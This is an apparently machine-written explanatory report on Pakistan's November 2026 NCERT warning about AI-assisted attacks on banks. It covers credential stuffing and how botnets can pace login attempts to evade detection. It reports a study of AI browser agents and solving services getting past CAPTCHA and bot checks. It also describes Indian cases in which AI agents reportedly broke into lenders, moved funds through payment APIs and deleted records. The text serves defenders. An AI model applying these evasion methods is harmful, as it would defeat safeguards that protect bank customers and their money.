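# Pakistan's November 2026 warning of AI-enabled attacks on banks

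## The warning of 5 November 2026 and the agency behind it

On 5 November 2026 Pakistan's National Cyber Emergency Response Team (NCERT, also called National CERT) warned banks and the operators of critical infrastructure that attackers were increasingly using artificial intelligence (AI). The warning was an advisory, a notice that describes a threat and recommends defences. NCERT also named three related kinds of tool: bots, which are programs that act automatically online; botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices controlled by one attacker; and agentic tools, in which an AI model plans and carries out a series of steps, using other programs, with little human direction. NCERT is a government body, unrelated to the Indian education council with the same initials.

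Pakistani newspapers reported the warning on 7 November, and this account relies on press reports, not the advisory itself. The fullest report in English is The Express Tribune's *AI tools increase cyberattack risks* (2026). Some details appear only in Dunya's Urdu report, *سائبر حملوں کے خطرات بڑھ گئے* ("Cyberattack dangers have grown"). Two shorter pieces draw on other Pakistani papers. UA.News' *NCERT warns banks and infrastructure operators about AI cyberattacks* condenses a story in the daily Dawn, and Pakistan Press Foundation's *NCERT warns of AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) uses Dawn, The News and Business Recorder. The reports agree on almost everything, but in a few places small differences in wording change the meaning.

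### What NCERT said attackers are doing

Most of the advisory concerns what could happen. Its main claim about the present is that attackers increasingly use AI, bots, botnets and agentic tools in credential-based and coordinated attacks. In a credential-based attack, the attacker logs in with stolen, guessed or reused details and does not need to break the software. The press reports do not explain what NCERT meant by "coordinated", but the term usually describes an attack that uses many machines or several stages under one plan.

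NCERT said these tools "may help" criminals to "broaden the scale, speed and sophistication of their operations", according to The Express Tribune. Dunya reports more firmly that the tools are already making attacks faster and more complex. The Express Tribune quotes NCERT directly in English, while Dunya paraphrases it in Urdu, so the weaker claim is safer. According to UA.News, NCERT said that AI and automation "can" carry out reconnaissance (collecting information about a target), find vulnerabilities, attack logins and launch coordinated attacks.

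Because NCERT put all four tools into one list, a rise in ordinary bot traffic would make a good part of its claim about the present true, even if no attacker had used an AI model. Bots and botnets are much older than today's AI models, and a bank's login page can suffer an enormous automated attack without any AI. Finding out whether AI is changing attacks on banks requires evidence about AI specifically, and the press accounts give no figure, period or source for the word "growing".

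NCERT has raised attackers' use of AI at least once outside the November warning. An undated page on its website describes a talk on threats to banks by Adeela Waqar, its director of labs, who said threat actors were increasingly exploiting AI-powered tools and also spoke of advanced phishing and targeted attacks on frontline bank staff. The November claim was therefore not isolated, but it is still an assertion by the agency.

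### The three scenarios for banks

NCERT named four parts of a bank that attackers could target: core banking systems, digital banking platforms, payment systems and customer-facing applications. The core banking system is the bank's central record of accounts, balances and transactions. Customers never access it directly. A phone app requests a balance from the bank's servers through an application programming interface (API), which programs use to exchange requests. Pakistan Times' *Pakistan's National CERT warns of AI-driven cyber threats to banks* and Dunya also list banking APIs among the possible targets.

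According to the advisory, attackers could then run automated attacks on credentials, manipulate the account balances that customers see, or disrupt online services, leaving customers unable to log in or pay.

The last of these, altering displayed balances, is the least familiar. An attacker who changes the number on a customer's screen has not moved any money, and the core banking system still holds the correct figure. The harm comes from how customers react when their savings appear to be gone, and Dunya reports that NCERT was concerned about panic. The Pakistan Press Foundation's digest omits the word "displayed" and refers to "the manipulation of account balances", which suggests that attackers might rewrite the accounts themselves. The other reports that describe the scenario include the word, and the remedy NCERT proposed also suggests that it meant false displays. NCERT asked banks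 to compare the balance shown in the app with the core record. This would reveal a false display but not a change to the core record, because the app would then show the altered figure too.

The three scenarios in the press accounts do not include theft, but NCERT must have considered it, because the warning signs it listed include abnormal transactions and unauthorised access to payment systems.

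### Infrastructure and the one incident cited

For critical infrastructure, NCERT described weak points more than attacks. It listed third-party service providers, internet of things devices (network-connected equipment such as sensors, cameras and thermostats), vulnerabilities in industrial control systems and insecure remote access. Attackers could use these to reach factories, transport, the water supply, oil and gas installations, power plants and electricity grids.

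These sectors all use operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, grids and refrigerators. An intruder in an office network can steal or lock up files, but one in OT can change a pressure or a temperature, which is why NCERT warned that a compromise "could disrupt physical processes and critical services", as quoted by The Express Tribune.

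NCERT cited recent attacks on supermarket refrigerators and freezers in Europe to illustrate that attacks on connected equipment have physical and commercial consequences. It added that nobody had confirmed a role for AI in the European attacks. The press accounts mention no other incident, so the warning's only reported example did not involve Pakistan or a bank.

### The warning signs

An indicator, in this field, is an observable sign that an attack may be under way. NCERT gave banks a list of them:

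- frequent automated login attempts and repeated authentication failures
- credential stuffing, in which a program tries usernames and passwords leaked from one service on another
- unusual API requests
- changes to an application's configuration
- abnormal transaction patterns
- differences between core banking records and the balances customers see
- unauthorised access to payment systems

Credential stuffing and configuration changes come from Dunya; the rest are in the English reports too.

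The warning signs for infrastructure are mostly changes that no operator ordered: new parameters in a refinery, pipeline, electricity grid or power station, or unexpected changes to pressure, temperature, cooling or heating controls. NCERT also listed unusual remote access sessions and unauthorised changes to the configuration of connected devices and operational technology.

These signs are sensible to watch for, but general. The reports contain no internet addresses to block, names of malicious programs or thresholds, so each bank has to know its normal traffic well enough to recognise what is "unusual" or "abnormal". None of the signs distinguishes attacks that use AI from those that do not. A simple script of the kind criminals have used for years produces the same burst of failed logins as a sophisticated AI agent would. A bank that watched for every sign on the list might catch more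 attacks and still be unable to tell NCERT whether they involved AI.

### The recommendations

NCERT asked financial institutions to review the security of their core banking systems, APIs, payment gateways (the services that pass payments between merchants, customers and banks), digital banking applications and connections to outside companies. It recommended safeguards against automated logins, as well as multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code, a device or a passkey. It also asked for integrity checks, which show whether data such as the balance in an app still matches the authoritative record. Dunya reports that NCERT recommended independent checks on transactions too. NCERT also asked banks to watch for bot-driven logins, signs of service disruption and abnormal API activity.

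Most of this advice addresses the three scenarios fairly directly. MFA and limits on automated logins address attacks on credentials, and integrity checks address false balances. Disruption of services gets the least attention. Press accounts say banks should monitor for it, and the only other relevant advice is a general request that all organisations plan for business continuity.

NCERT advised utilities to identify which of their connected devices and control systems are exposed to the internet, restrict direct internet and remote access to them, and limit the maintenance connections that outside contractors use. It also advised separating the networks that run equipment from office networks, so that an intruder who gets into an employee's email cannot then reach a valve. Its other recommendations were continuous monitoring of access, regular security updates and backup procedures for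 essential operations.

Organisations in every sector should assess how ready they are for AI-driven and bot-based attacks, keep logs, strengthen their plans for responding to incidents and continuing to operate during them, and report suspicious events.

Very little in the advisory's recommendations is specific to AI, which is a strength, because they can be right even if the claim about AI turns out to be overstated. A bank can decide, without settling whether attackers are using AI agents, that a stolen password alone should not be enough to get into an account.

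### What the press accounts leave out

No report of the advisory names a particular attacker. The most specific description is "threat actors and sophisticated cyber criminal groups", which The Express Tribune quotes. The reports also don't mention any Pakistani bank or utility hit by an AI-assisted attack, and they give no count of attacks or severity rating.

Newspapers may have caused some of these gaps, since NCERT's advisories have often been fuller than this. National CERT's *Cyber Vigilance Required in the Wake of Rising Geopolitical/Regional Unrest* (2025) carries a reference number, NCA-18.042725, and the label "high-priority", and it has a section that lists state-sponsored groups, criminal gangs and hacktivists as likely attackers. A later notice named much the same three, according to ProPakistani's *Govt Issues Cyber Alert Over Threats to Military Equipment and Banks* (2026).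 The November text may have had a similar section that reporters left out. They are less likely to have left out a Pakistani victim, because an AI-enabled attack on a bank in Pakistan would have been the headline.

Neighbouring countries' warnings from the same month show how much detail such a notice can contain. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* reports that Indian agencies, in advisories of 3 and 4 November, named an attacker, listed the kinds of firm it had hit and asked institutions to report incidents within six hours. Bangladesh's response team rated the risk "high" on 17 November, though an official there told the Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika that nobody in the country was believed to have fallen victim. This is not unusual, since response teams exist partly to issue warnings before there is a domestic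 victim. Arab News' *Pakistan's digital economy cannot outgrow its defenses*, an opinion article from later in November, likewise reads the Pakistani advisory as a warning about what comes next.

Ansari (2026) reported another NCERT advisory in *Cyberattacks Feared on Key Digital Systems of Government and Financial Institutions* on 26 October, ten days before the one on AI.

### What NCERT is and whom its advisories bind

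A computer emergency response team, or CERT, collects information about threats, warns the organisations it serves, helps them when an attack succeeds and then studies what happened. Many countries have a national one. The legal basis for Pakistan's is the *Computer Emergency Response Team Rules, 2023*, which the information technology ministry issued under sections 49 and 51 of the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act of 2016. Consultations with government bodies and regulators had begun in August 2021, according to a Press Information Department statement. The Legal 500's *Computer Emergency Response Team Rules 2023*, a summary for lawyers, attributes the rules to continual spyware attacks on government websites and the hacking of those sites.

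The rules create three tiers, with National CERT at the top, teams for sectors such as telecoms, banking, power and defence below it, and individual organisations at the bottom. National CERT coordinates the others and must operate around the clock. It takes over when a sector's team cannot deal with an attack or when an attack spreads across several sectors. Its other services include security audits, malware analysis, training and announcements. A CERT is to send advisories to the organisations it serves by signed email or through a secure channel.

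The rules initially set up NCERT as a project with funding from the information technology ministry, while Pakistan Times places it under the Cabinet Division, which serves the federal cabinet.

Whether an NCERT advisory is binding depends on who receives it. Rule 6 requires all federal and provincial CERTs to comply with advisories from the "Government CERT", the team responsible for the public sector. NCERT fills that role until the government sets up a separate team, so these CERTs must follow the advisories it issues in that capacity.

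Private banks may count as critical information infrastructure, a status that the responsible ministry can give to private as well as public systems. National CERT again stands in for the team that is supposed to look after such infrastructure. Rule 7, which covers this role, provides for overseeing and coordinating, and for private operators "a coordinating and/or supporting role" in handling incidents. Unlike rule 6, it contains no duty to comply. Neither rule obliges a private bank to adopt MFA or integrity checks because National CERT has recommended them.

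The wording of the press reports fits this. In the English reports, NCERT "urged", "recommended" and "advised". Only Dunya's headline comes closer to an order, with a directive to public and private institutions to tighten security immediately.

On cybersecurity, banks answer mainly to their regulator, the State Bank of Pakistan. In February 2026 it launched its own strategy for resisting cyberattacks with a letter to the presidents and chief executives of all banks, *Launch of Cyber Shield Cyber Resilience Strategy for SBP Regulated Entities (2025-2030)* (2026). Other agencies can also instruct banks through it. ProPakistani's *Govt Issues Financial Sector Cyber Security Advisory As Threats Rise* (2024) reports that in March 2024 the government issued a cybersecurity advisory for the financial sector and told the State Bank to pass it to the banks and return a certificate of compliance to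 a board in the Cabinet Division. The certificate requirement made someone responsible for checking compliance. The press accounts of the November 2026 advisory mention no such instruction to the State Bank and no certificate.

In July 2026, NCERT's director general, Haider Abbas, proposed a National Cyber Security Authority under the prime minister and penalties for institutions that fail to put security measures in place, according to Samaa TV's *Pakistan thwarted over 400 cyberattacks in 2026, calls for AI law*. At the time, the cabinet had not yet approved baseline security standards for government institutions.

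## How the attacks on banks would work and how well the advised defences stop them

Press reports on the advisory mention false balances and attacks on logins but do not explain how an attacker would carry out either. Credential stuffing, the login attack, is better documented, and criminals were using it long before they had useful AI models.

### From a leaked password to an account

Credential stuffing works because people reuse passwords. When criminals steal the customer database of a shop or a gaming forum, some of the usernames and passwords in it also work at a bank. An attacker gathers such lists and has a program try each pair on the bank's login page. Nearly all the attempts fail, but the program records the few logins that work. The attacker then uses them to change the contact details, add a payee and move the money out, or sells them to someone who will. *Detecting stuffing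 of a user's credentials at her own accounts* (2019) describes this as a dominant method of taking over accounts, but cautions that some of the figures come from companies that sell defences and might exaggerate.

An attack of this kind hit Australian pension funds in 2025. Moneysmart, the Australian government's personal finance website, identified the method as credential stuffing. AustralianSuper (2025) announced on 4 April that criminals might have used up to 600 members' stolen passwords to log in and attempt fraud. A week later it put the number at around 600 of its 3.5 million accounts. TechRadar's *Australia's largest pension funds hit by hackers, thousands of dollars stolen* cites a Reuters report, based on an anonymous source, that four members lost a total of AU$500,000.

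The obvious defence is to limit how many logins one internet address may attempt, which works very well against a single machine. *The 23andMe Data Breach* (2025), a study of a credential-stuffing attack on a genetic testing company, cites an experiment with honeypots, decoy computers set up to attract attackers. In that experiment, a tool that blocks an address after three attempts cut login attempts by 99.2%. The study concludes that such limits slow credential stuffing but do not end it.

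A botnet can get around a limit on login attempts per address because each hijacked device has its own connection, often in an ordinary home, and makes too few attempts to reach the limit. The bank can't lower the limit to one or two, because mobile networks often put many customers behind a single address. Locking an account after several wrong passwords doesn't help much either, because the attacker has one password for each username and tries it once.

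In an illustrative example, an attacker has 10 million leaked username-password pairs, of which 0.5% are valid at the bank, and controls 100,000 hijacked devices. Each device makes five attempts an hour, so the botnet makes 500,000 attempts an hour and gets through the list in 20 hours, finding 50,000 working logins. Each device tries only 100 passwords in total, at an hourly rate that a household that had forgotten its passwords might match.

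No single device looks alarming, but the bank's total does, since 99.5% of the attacker's attempts fail. Suppose the bank normally receives 100,000 genuine attempts an hour and customers get a tenth of them wrong. The attack then raises the failure rate across the whole bank from 10% to 85%. An attacker can hide better by going more slowly, at a price in time:

| Attempts by each device | Time to finish the list | Attack attempts an hour | Share of all logins that fail |
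|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0 | 10% |
| Five an hour | 20 hours | 500,000 | 85% |
| One an hour | 100 hours | 100,000 | 55% |
| One every ten hours | 42 days | 10,000 | 18% |

The botnet could lower the rate to 11%, which might pass for ordinary variation, only by limiting each device to one attempt every hundred hours. Trying the whole list would then take almost 14 months, and many customers would have changed their passwords by the time the botnet reached their accounts. It is therefore worth counting the "repeated authentication failures" on NCERT's list of warning signs across the whole bank as well as by address.

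A bank can detect the attack more easily than it can tell which logins are the attacker's. At the fastest pace in the table, the botnet logs in successfully 2,500 times an hour and genuine customers 90,000 times, all with the right password. A second factor can stop an attacker who has the password. If it stops 99% of takeovers, the attacker gets into 500 accounts instead of 50,000.

### What AI changes

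Ordinary software can do everything in that example. Using a language model for each attempt would mostly add cost, because typing a known password into a known form takes no judgement. AI is more useful for finding a weak login page, adapting when the page changes, getting past bot checks, and persuading customers to hand over information missing from the list.

Attacks on South Korean financial firms in October 2026 are a recent example of AI in reconnaissance. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reports that within days seven firms disclosed leaks affecting more than 67,000 people. The attackers avoided the banks' core networks and repeatedly probed less protected systems used by employees, outside contractors and loan agents. Investigators found traces of ARTEX AI, an open-source program that searches for security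 holes with little human direction, on a server they believe the attackers used. This type of AI agent can scan one system, adapt to what it finds and move on to the next.

The Korean case links AI to credential stuffing more closely than anything in the accounts of NCERT's warning, because the newspaper also lists credential stuffing among the likely techniques. It is still weak evidence of how much the AI did. Traces of a tool on a server suggest that the attackers had it, but do not show which of the weak points it found or whether a person with an ordinary scanner would have taken much longer.

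AI differs from older automation mainly in its ability to adapt to a site's responses. A conventional script follows fixed steps, so if the bank moves a button or starts returning a new error message, the script fails until somebody rewrites it. India's response team, CERT-In, wrote in its 4 November advisory that the AI tools in a campaign it attributes to a group called Crafty Falcon can generate large numbers of customised attack scripts and change methods according to a target's response, Hindustan Times reported. Small changes to a bank's login page, which used to take attackers days to work around, therefore delay them less now.

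The evidence on tailored phishing is weaker. In phishing, a criminal poses as a trusted organisation to get someone to reveal a password or code. Personal details make the message more convincing, and the Korean leaks included names, contact details, annual incomes and loan limits. A language model can turn each record into a personal message in good Korean, or Urdu, at almost no cost. *日本は詐欺グループにとって「コスパがいい国」* ("Japan is a 'good-value country' for fraud groups") (Fukuzawa, 2026) describes a briefing by the security company Trend Micro, whose chief fraud analyst expected generative AI to make fraud more sophisticated and more frequent. That is a forecast from a company that sells protection. As evidence of actual use, the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp has reported phishing emails in which the sender's instructions to an AI model were still visible.

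Leaked data can make phishing more convincing without any AI. Mynavi News' *金融庁、不審メールの増加を警告* (2026) ("Financial Services Agency warns of increase in suspicious emails") reports that on 6 November, one day after NCERT's advisory, Japan's financial regulator told customers to expect scammers to impersonate real companies more skilfully because of recent data breaches.

### Telling programs from people

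NCERT asked banks for safeguards against automated logins. The familiar one is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Newer checks instead examine the browser and the visitor's behaviour in the background and score how likely the visit is to be genuine.

Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds in *Broken Gates*. They built seven login pages, protected them with four widely used products, and attacked them with seven commercial services that solve CAPTCHAs for a small fee, using software, paid workers or both. They also attacked the pages with eight AI browser agents, programs in which a language model operates a web browser.

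The solving services passed almost every check. All seven passed Google's older puzzle-based check in each of their 100 trials. Only two services attempted the study's hardest puzzles, with success rates of 58% and 100%. The services did much worse on Google's score-based check, passing it 23% of the time on average, and the best passed it 63% of the time. However, six services always passed Cloudflare's Turnstile, which also works mainly in the background, so removing the puzzle does not by itself stop them.

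The AI agents had mixed results. One failed every check in 20 attempts at each, and another refused to fill in login forms because of its maker's safety policy. The agents that solved puzzles reliably tended to be those whose makers had added a dedicated puzzle-solving component. Passing the score-based check depended largely on the browser an agent ran in, and its reasoning made little difference. When the researchers gave previously rejected agents a browser environment that the check already trusted, they passed in nearly every trial, with no change to the AI model.

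AI agents can pass bot checks, as NCERT's warning implies, but their advantage over older methods is smaller than it sounds because cheap solving services had already made puzzles a weak barrier. Ousat and colleagues also cite an analysis of 22 active credential-stuffing groups, which found that 65% of attacks used solving services and home internet connections, and that 85% of the targeted organisations had bot detection. The tests were limited because they ran few trials with each agent and did not use a bank's pages, and because a large bank can combine these products with its own records of each customer's devices and habits.

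In the illustrative attack, even a check that let through 23% of attempts would reduce the logins gained from one run through the list from 50,000 to 11,500. The attacker could retry the rejected attempts, but that would take time and add to the traffic the bank could notice.

Another approach tracks suspicious logins by customer rather than by device. *Detecting stuffing of a user's credentials at her own accounts* proposes that websites jointly count how many sites have recently had suspicious login attempts on the same person's accounts. Above a set threshold, a site treats the next login as abuse even if the password is correct. A botnet cannot avoid this count by changing addresses. But forgetful people behave in much the same way, trying their three or four usual passwords at one site after another, so the threshold has to allow for them. The scheme also needs companies to cooperate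 on security, and competing banks would be hard to persuade.

### How well a second factor holds

The evidence is stronger for MFA than for any other defence NCERT recommended. Two large studies, one at Google and one at Microsoft, used records of real attacks.

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts in early 2018. Bots made 300,000 of them, phishers about 51,000, and attackers targeting a particular victim 453. Each time, Google asked for further proof of identity, and the researchers checked whether the attacker provided it. The Next Web (2019) reports the corresponding results for physical security keys, small devices that the user plugs in or taps.

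Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied organisations' Microsoft accounts between April and September 2022. They estimated that attackers got into 1.0071% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of those with it, a reduction of 99.2%. A second sample, closer to credential stuffing, contained 7,861 accounts with MFA whose leaked passwords attackers had definitely tried to use. MFA stopped 98.6% of those attacks.

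| Second factor | Bots stopped (Doerfler and colleagues) | Phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped | Failures with a leaked password (Meyer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% | 1.66% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% | 0.97% |
| Physical security key | 100% | 100% | 100% | not reported |

App-generated codes failed 0.99% of the time in the Microsoft sample, about as often as prompts. Questions about things the user knows, such as a backup email address, did far worse in the Google study, stopping 73% of bots and 10% of phishing attacks.

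The 99% in the worked example is within the range that these results show for real systems. At Microsoft's failure rates, an attacker with 50,000 working passwords would get into about 830 accounts if they were protected by text codes, or 485 if they were protected by prompts. A bank's figures could be better or worse. Both companies were studying their own products, and neither assigned MFA at random, so the organisations and people who used it may have been more careful in other ways. Doerfler and colleagues also warn that some bots only test whether a password works and never attempt the second step, which inflates the 100% figure for bots.

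The table also helps explain why AI might matter more to MFA than to password guessing. Text codes stopped 96% of ordinary phishing but only 76% of attacks on chosen victims, because an attacker who studies one person can deceive them much more convincingly. This used to take too long to be worthwhile for most accounts. If AI makes tailored attacks nearly as quick to prepare as a mass email, the 76% figure would apply to many more customers. Out of 50,000 customers, 76% protection leaves 12,000 exposed, compared with 2,000 at 96%. This is an inference from data that predate today's models, and the targeted sample was small, but a bank choosing between types of MFA should take it seriously.

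The main way around codes is real-time phishing. The victim follows a link to a copy of the bank's website and enters a password, which the criminal's server immediately passes to the real bank. The bank sends a code to the victim's phone. The victim types it into the copy as well, and the criminal uses it before it expires. An app that generates codes has the same weakness as a text message, since neither checks which website the victim is using. A prompt can fail too, because the victim is expecting one and approves it.

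Passkeys close this gap. A passkey is a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The bank holds one, and the customer's phone or computer keeps the other and uses it only after a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. The device ties the passkey to the genuine website's address, so a copy of the site at a different address receives nothing the criminal can relay. Physical security keys use the same principle. NCERT said in March 2026 that it preferred passkeys, but the press reports of its November advisory mention only MFA in general.

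The largest recent test outside technology companies was in Japan. In early 2025 criminals began taking over brokerage accounts and using them to buy and sell shares. Real-time phishing was one of the causes, according to Fukuzawa's article. Unauthorised logins fell 97%, from 5,484 in April 2025 to 160 in June 2026, according to Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026). Between the same two months, the value of shares sold by intruders fell from about 162.5 billion yen to about 0.7 billion. In both months most of the intruders who got in made trades, so the improvement came from keeping them out.

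The timing makes it hard to credit passkeys with this. The Financial Services Agency asked brokers to make phishing-resistant MFA mandatory by the end of June 2026, but unauthorised logins had already fallen to 325 in September 2025, and the published figures end in June 2026. Brokers had been making ordinary MFA compulsory since the spring of 2025, except for customers who opted out. Trend Micro (2025), in *多要素認証の必須化後も減っていない「証券口座乗っ取り」の現状* ("Brokerage account hijackings have not fallen even after mandatory MFA"), judged at the time that this had not helped. The regulator's later figures suggest that this judgement was premature, since they show that April was the peak.

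Criminals may also have moved on to easier targets. According to ASCII.jp's *Amazonを騙るフィッシング詐欺だけで3万件超！* (2026) ("Over 30,000 phishing reports impersonating Amazon alone"), Japan's anti-phishing council received no reports of emails impersonating brokers in September 2026. Reports of all kinds of phishing rose by about 15% that month to 94,661, and Amazon was the company most often impersonated. If so, the brokers' defences worked, but criminals could now target banks whose logins are weaker than the brokers'.

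Passkeys can be misused if a criminal takes over the account where they are stored. Many phones copy passkeys to the owner's Google or Apple account so that they survive the loss of the device. ITmedia's *「パスキーだから安心」が危ない？* (2026) ("Is 'it's a passkey, so I'm safe' dangerous?") reports that in October 2026 the Japanese broker SBI Securities warned of suspected cases at other firms in which criminals had hijacked such an account and used the passkeys or password notes inside it. SBI also told customers to ignore text messages asking them to re-register a passkey. A bank account that relies on a copied passkey is only as safe as the Google or Apple account that holds it, including the phone number and address used to recover that account.

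Every extra check also stops some genuine customers. In the Google study, 52% of legitimate users at first failed to sign in when challenged, though 97% got in within a short time. A bank with millions of customers needs a way to help those who have lost their phones, and criminals will try to use it too.

### Watching the APIs

A customer's app normally logs in, fetches a balance, lists recent payments and perhaps makes a new one, sending requests to the bank's APIs for each step. API monitoring records the usual volume and order of these requests and raises an alarm when they change, for example when one session requests data on hundreds of accounts or a payment request arrives without the steps that should come before it.

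The evidence for API monitoring is much thinner than for MFA. Trend Micro's *Modern Bank Heists 2026*, based on a survey of 46 security chiefs at financial firms in June 2026, found that 55% had seen more attacks on their APIs. That is a reason to monitor APIs, but it doesn't show how many attacks monitoring catches, and the sample is small. Monitoring might also miss an attacker who uses a stolen password in the bank's own app, because the requests would be normal.

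A bank therefore needs controls on what a session can do after login. India's agencies recommended daily and per-transaction limits, checks on the recipient's details, and a rule that no payment leaves until it has every required approval. After its attack, AustralianSuper similarly stopped members from changing their bank and contact details online for a time and made them phone instead. This inconvenienced millions of people who had not been attacked, but it blocked a step that many account thieves need, whether or not they use AI.

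### A false balance over a correct record

A balance passes through several pieces of software between the core banking system and a customer's screen. The bank's servers sometimes take it from a temporary copy instead of querying the core each time, then send it to the app or web page that displays it. An attacker who controls any of these later stages can change the balance the customer sees without changing the core record.

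The customer's own device is one such place. Fox News' *Hackers can steal money and make your bank account look intact* describes malicious software that keeps the displayed balance normal to hide a theft from the victim. This is rare and usually requires a compromised phone, according to the article. NCERT's scenario is the reverse, with the money safe but the screen suggesting otherwise. To alarm a bank's customers in general this way, an attacker would have to infect many phones.

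Web pages are a wider route for attackers because banks often load parts of them from outside companies. Black Enterprise's *Bank Glitches And A Massive Cyberattack* (2026) reports that on 17 November attackers inserted malicious code through Optimizely, a tool for testing and personalising websites. The attack affected 178 Optimizely users, including the bank HSBC, and the code tried to capture card details and redirect cryptocurrency payments. Nobody reported altered balances, but code that can read a payment page and change a payment address could in principle also change a balance displayed on the pages it reaches.

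The closest match to NCERT's scenario happened by accident. On the day AustralianSuper disclosed its stolen-password attack, so many members tried to check their savings that the website, app and call centre struggled, and some members saw a balance of $0. The fund told members that their accounts were secure. CPO Magazine also describes the rush and the fund's explanation that most of the zeros were a glitch. The attack affected about 600 accounts, but far more members had reason to fear that their pensions were gone. NCERT's scenario is technically plausible, but in none of these three cases did an attacker deliberately show false balances to a bank's customers.

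It is harder to judge whether such an attack would cause a run on a bank. After the Korean breaches, demand deposits at the five largest banks fell 3%, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October, according to The Korea Times' *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026). The financial regulator had found no sign that the leaked data could be used directly for payments. If the breaches caused the outflow, customers moved a great deal of money without any theft from accounts. But people move deposits for many reasons at the start of a month, and the newspaper's figures do not separate withdrawals made out of fear from other withdrawals.

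Customers can also suspect an attack when there is none. According to IBTimes UK's *Are US Banks Under Cyberattack?*, when a software bug disrupted JPMorgan Chase on 16 November 2026, social media users quickly blamed hackers and named several other banks as victims. A wrong balance would frighten customers more than an error message, and they could easily share a screenshot of it.

The direct remedy is the integrity check that NCERT recommended, which compares the app's balance with the core's. If the core holds 80,000 rupees and the app is about to show zero, the check raises an alarm, and the bank can replace the balance with a notice that it is temporarily unavailable. The check has to allow for harmless differences, such as a card payment that only one system has counted so far, or staff will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

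A comparison made inside the bank's servers can catch a figure that someone altered there, but it will miss one that malicious code changes afterwards on the web page or phone. To catch these later changes, a bank can set up test accounts with known balances and have a program log in from outside, as a customer would, and read what appears on the screen. This would not reveal malware on one customer's phone.

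The independent transaction checks that Dunya mentions could catch a change to the core record itself, which an integrity check would miss, although Dunya does not explain what NCERT meant by them. Adding up an account's transactions from a separate record would expose such a change. For example, an account that started the day with 100,000 rupees and paid out 20,000 should hold 80,000, whatever the core now shows. This works only if the attacker cannot reach the separate record, and the Indian agencies reported that the intruders there had been deleting records.

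## Reported AI-assisted intrusions at financial firms in India and Chile

The attacks most similar to those NCERT warned about are in India, where criminals have been stealing money through financial firms' own payment systems. CERT-In, India's response team, blames Crafty Falcon for the thefts and reports that the group uses AI tools to carry out much of the work. Bangladesh's response team has since described an intrusion at a Chilean lender in which investigators found some of the same tools.

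### Three Indian warnings in four weeks

CERT-In issued the first warning on 9 October 2026. Its title, given in Business Standard's *Cert-In warns banks, fintech firms of AI-driven fund transfer fraud*, refers to criminals exploiting payment and disbursement APIs to make unauthorised transfers but does not mention AI.

The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), part of the home ministry, and CERT-In jointly issued the second warning on 3 November, and it focused on AI. *MHA's I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud* (Ranjan, 2026) reports that the agencies said criminals were using AI agents to break into financial firms, take money through payment APIs and erase the evidence. They told firms to align their security with CERT-In's 38-page guide from May, *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation*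 (2026).

A day later, CERT-In's financial-sector team updated the October warning. Mint reports that the team rated the campaign critical and wrote that it was still receiving reports of successful attacks. The team introduced the name Crafty Falcon in this update. Mint and Hindustan Times use the name for the attacker and Business Standard uses it for the campaign, so it may refer to one gang or several that work in a similar way.

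The evidence of intrusions is firmer for smaller lenders and payment companies than for banks, the subject of Pakistan's warning. According to Hindustan Times, CERT-In analysed incident reports from lenders without a full banking licence, digital lending platforms, financial technology companies, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges. Banks are not on that list, although Mint includes them among the targets. Only ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns Banks, NBFCs, Fintechs As AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' Cyberattacks Escalate* (2026), a story from the news agency IANS, states that banks themselves reported successful intrusions.

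### How the thefts worked

The 3 November advisory mentions unpatched software and badly configured servers exposed to the internet among the attackers' ways in, and adds that customer websites and complaint-handling systems were becoming possible entry points. The 4 November advisory adds test systems, which are copies of a firm's software where its developers try out changes. Firms tend to guard test systems less carefully because no real money passes through them. But some shared passwords, access tokens or network connections with the live systems, which intruders used to reach the live ones.

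According to Business Today's *AI hackers use ₹1 test transactions to move bigger sums*, some of the flaws the attackers exploited were recently disclosed weaknesses in applications built with PHP and Node.js, which many websites use. A firm that took a few weeks to install updates, once an ordinary delay, could be exposed that whole time.

Once inside, the attackers targeted the systems that pay money out automatically. When a digital lender's software approves a loan, it sends an instruction through an API to a bank or payment company, which transfers the money. The bank or payment company accepts the instruction because it carries the right credentials and comes from an approved source. An intruder who controls the lender's system can send the same kind of instruction for a loan that doesn't exist, and it will look like an ordinary payout.

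The attackers often tested the route with a tiny transfer, sometimes a single rupee, and sent larger sums if it worked. The money went to several banks, into mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen funds. The attackers quickly moved it on or withdrew it, using two of India's interbank transfer systems. Then they deleted transaction records, which made it harder to investigate the theft and recover the money.

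The agencies found unauthorised transactions of several crore rupees (tens of millions) in individual cases. The press accounts don't give a total for the campaign or the number of victims.

The test payment gives a firm a chance to catch the theft early. CERT-In advised firms to flag one-rupee payments to new recipients when larger ones follow, and to impose a waiting period before a new recipient can receive more. Limits on payouts also help. If a lender caps its automated payouts at 10 million rupees a day, thieves need five days instead of a few minutes to take 50 million, and the lender could notice the missing money after the first day. A busy lender would have to set the cap much higher, though, because its genuine loans go out through the same channel.

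CERT-In had sent earlier advisories to a restricted audience, and it reported successful attacks on firms that had received them and already taken corrective steps. The attackers deliberately returned to some firms, including ones that had only partly closed the gaps. They also struck on weekends and holidays, when fewer people were watching. An AI agent could make repeat attacks easier by rechecking a long list of former victims, but a patient human criminal could do the same.

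### The three lenders attacked in October

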